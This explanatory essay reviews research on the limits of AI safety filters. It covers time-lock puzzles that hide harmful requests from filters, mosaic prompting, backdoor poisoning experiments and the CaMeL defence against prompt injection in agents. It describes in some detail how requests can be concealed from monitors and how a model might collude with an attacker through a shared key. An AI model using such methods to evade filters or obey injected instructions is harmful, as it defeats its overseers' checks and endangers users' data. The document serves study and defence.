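Companies want filters that need much less compute than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no such filter can work. For any program that writes innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a model, and a program that writes harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem considers only filters that accept most innocent prompts.

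The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A person can make such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a fixed amount of computing that nobody can shorten, even by using many computers at once. The harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that looks like the random choices that go into any ordinary piece of writing. A fast filter cannot open the puzzle in time, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, but the model opens the puzzle and carries out the request.

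No ordinary model is known to behave like this. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may look contrived, but they answer that cryptographers have learned to take contrived weaknesses seriously. A weakness in Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts as programs, looked like a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions of their result in which the model cooperates with the attacker. For example, if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing time than the model will fail.

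Ball and colleagues also consider filters that check the model's answers, in cases where a program can't recognise the harm because it appears only when somebody acts on the answer. They prove that harmful answers can then be indistinguishable from harmless ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model.

All these filters work from outside the model, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters that lack access to the model's architecture and weights. A probe reads the model's intermediate results, so it does not have to solve the puzzle itself. By the time their model obeys a hidden request, it has solved the puzzle, and those results contain the request in plain form. Someone who knew where to look could read it with little extra computation.

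This is a good theoretical reason to prefer probes to small external filters. It is not a guarantee, because someone who builds a model to hide requests from filters could also try to hide them from probes. Even if the model wasn't built to hide anything, engineers would have to find the right place to look and recognise what they found.

### Harm that no single answer contains

The previous theorems limit what a filter can do in a reasonable time. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov and colleagues argue that some filters are impossible even with unlimited time. They distinguish judging a text by its form, such as whether it includes a forbidden word, from judging it by its meaning. They argue that because models can follow instructions so flexibly, nobody can reliably censor their output by meaning, and the problem can be undecidable (no program can give the right answer in every case).

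The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a given computer program will ever stop. Suppose a model writes a program that searches for a number with a certain property and deletes the user's files if it finds one. The program is harmful only if the search succeeds, and no general method can determine this for every such program. Reading the model's activations doesn't help, because the answer depends on what the program will do, and the model may not have computed that.

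But undecidability rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A sound filter can reject good inputs, so it could reject any program it can't prove safe. For instance, it might accept only programs without file access. The drawback is the share of useful programs it rejects.

Glukhov and colleagues' other argument, which is harder to avoid, is that an attacker can combine several permitted answers into something forbidden. They call this mosaic prompting. Under the earlier specification that no output may contain a certain password, a user could ask for the password one character at a time. Every answer would meet the specification because none contains the whole password, but the user would still learn it.

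Better access to the network doesn't solve this either. Each question about one character might be harmless, and a perfectly accurate reading of the model's internals would confirm that. The problem is that the specification covers one answer at a time. An operator could instead make it cover everything a user has received, but the user might open several accounts or get some of the pieces elsewhere.

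### Circuits that are hard to find

Researchers who have all of a network's weights still have to interpret them. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are computationally hard. Hadad and colleagues, who certified that circuits match a network near chosen images, cite the paper.

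A short argument makes this plausible. A network with 100 parts has 2^100 possible circuits, or about 10^30, so nobody can try them all. Even checking one circuit can be difficult. For example, a network might output 1 when its input solves a certain logic puzzle and 0 otherwise. An empty circuit that always outputs 0 matches this network on every input exactly when the puzzle has no solution. As with verification, a fast way to check any circuit would therefore solve any such puzzle quickly. Access to the network's internals doesn't remove this difficulty, because the problem already assumes a complete description of the network.

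### Does this apply to networks that people train?

These worst-case hardness results show that difficult networks exist, but not that training produces them. Verifying a network is NP-complete, yet several verifiers solved every puzzle-based network in the 2026 competition. Hadad and colleagues found certified circuits in minutes by not requiring them to be the smallest possible.

A proof supports this reply for one type of backdoor. Attackers often plant a backdoor by poisoning, or adding examples to the training data that teach the model to respond to a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can convey the secret rule only through the labels on these examples. If training on the examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. These attackers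 therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results and wrap the total around at 1,024. The list was a trigger if the final number was at least 512. The table shows the range of scores over the four models after training with 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

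| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training lists (%) | Attacker's model, new lists (%) | Defender's model, new lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94 | 86–94 | 85–93 |
| Weighted sum | 82–87 | 50–51 | 48–51 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of the examples but learned nothing that worked on new lists. Three published attacks, with triggers based on grammar, writing style or word choice, gave similar results. The attacker's models averaged 79% to 90% and the defender's 80% to 88%.

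The theorem assumes the defender has representative examples of triggers, but in practice the defender may have none. Kaneko partly tested this case by using an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. When the trigger was a set of three to eight phrases that all had to appear, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with correct labels. When the set had ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

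The defender's copy of the rule is also a neural network that is right most of the time, and a filter that recognises 90% of triggers isn't sound. The cryptographic backdoors rely on editing the weights, tampering with the random numbers or designing the poisoned inputs around a secret key, and the theorem doesn't cover attackers who do any of these.

How much the hardness results matter therefore depends largely on who trained the network. A bank that buys a model from a company it doesn't trust has to take them seriously, because the company could build the worst case on purpose. They are weaker evidence for a developer who trained the model honestly, but that developer still has no proof that the network is easy to analyse, and the random-looking errors that weakened the compact proofs came from networks nobody had sabotaged.

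### Keeping instructions apart from data

A parameterised query protects a database without detecting attacks, because the programmer fixes the command before the user's text arrives. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues applied the same principle to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. Their system, CaMeL, defends against prompt injection without requiring any understanding of the network.

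Suppose a user asks an agent to send Ana the report that Ben mentioned in his last email. An ordinary agent reads Ben's email and then decides what to do, so an instruction hidden in the email can change its decision. In a system like CaMeL, a language model first writes a plan from the user's request alone:

1. Find Ben's last email.
2. Extract the name of the report.
3. Find the file with that name.
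4. Send it to Ana's address from the address book.

Ordinary software then carries out the plan. A separate model without access to tools reads the email and supplies the name of the report. If the email contains an instruction to forward every file to a stranger, this model may return a nonsensical name, but the plan has no step for forwarding every file, and the email can't add one.

This is a worst-case guarantee over everything an email could contain, and it holds because the model that writes the plan never reads the email. It doesn't depend on how many layers the network has or whether anyone can interpret them. It does depend on the software that runs the plan, but that is ordinary code, which people know how to test and sometimes verify.

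The specification is narrow, however, because untrusted text can still supply bad values for existing steps even though it can't add new ones. Ben's email, or one forged in his name, could name a confidential salary file, and the plan would send that file to Ana. CaMeL therefore also checks each use of a tool against a policy. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using the system in companies, these checks depend on where the data came from and on the context. A policy might allow the salary file to go only to people who already have permission to read it.

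*Operationalizing CaMeL* compares this approach with sandboxing, which restricts what a program may do on a computer. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the program send out private data in a message that looks normal. Checking where the data came from can stop that message. Such checks don't rely on matching known phrases, so rewording an instruction does little to evade them. They also work when a company can't see inside the model it uses.

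The checks also have weaknesses. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some Python features make a plan hard to analyse before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where information ends up. For example, if a plan stops with an error only when a secret number is above 100, anyone who sees whether it stopped learns something about the number, even though no step sent it to them. The paper points to FlowCaml, a language whose programs can be checked for such leaks before they run.

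This kind of design cannot prevent some other attacks. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, text on the page can still make the summary false without changing the plan the system carries out. The design also treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a user who asks for something harmful, and stopping jailbreaks is left to the filters.

The engineers who write the policies may not know exactly what to permit, a doubt Ray and Ligatti also raise about database filters. A policy can be so strict that it blocks useful work or so loose that it lets private data out. Some tasks also don't fit the design. If a user says "do whatever Ben asks in his email", nobody can write the full plan in advance, because the instructions are in the untrusted email. The agent can refuse, or it can ask the user to approve each step the email calls for, but then the protection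 depends on how carefully the user reads them.
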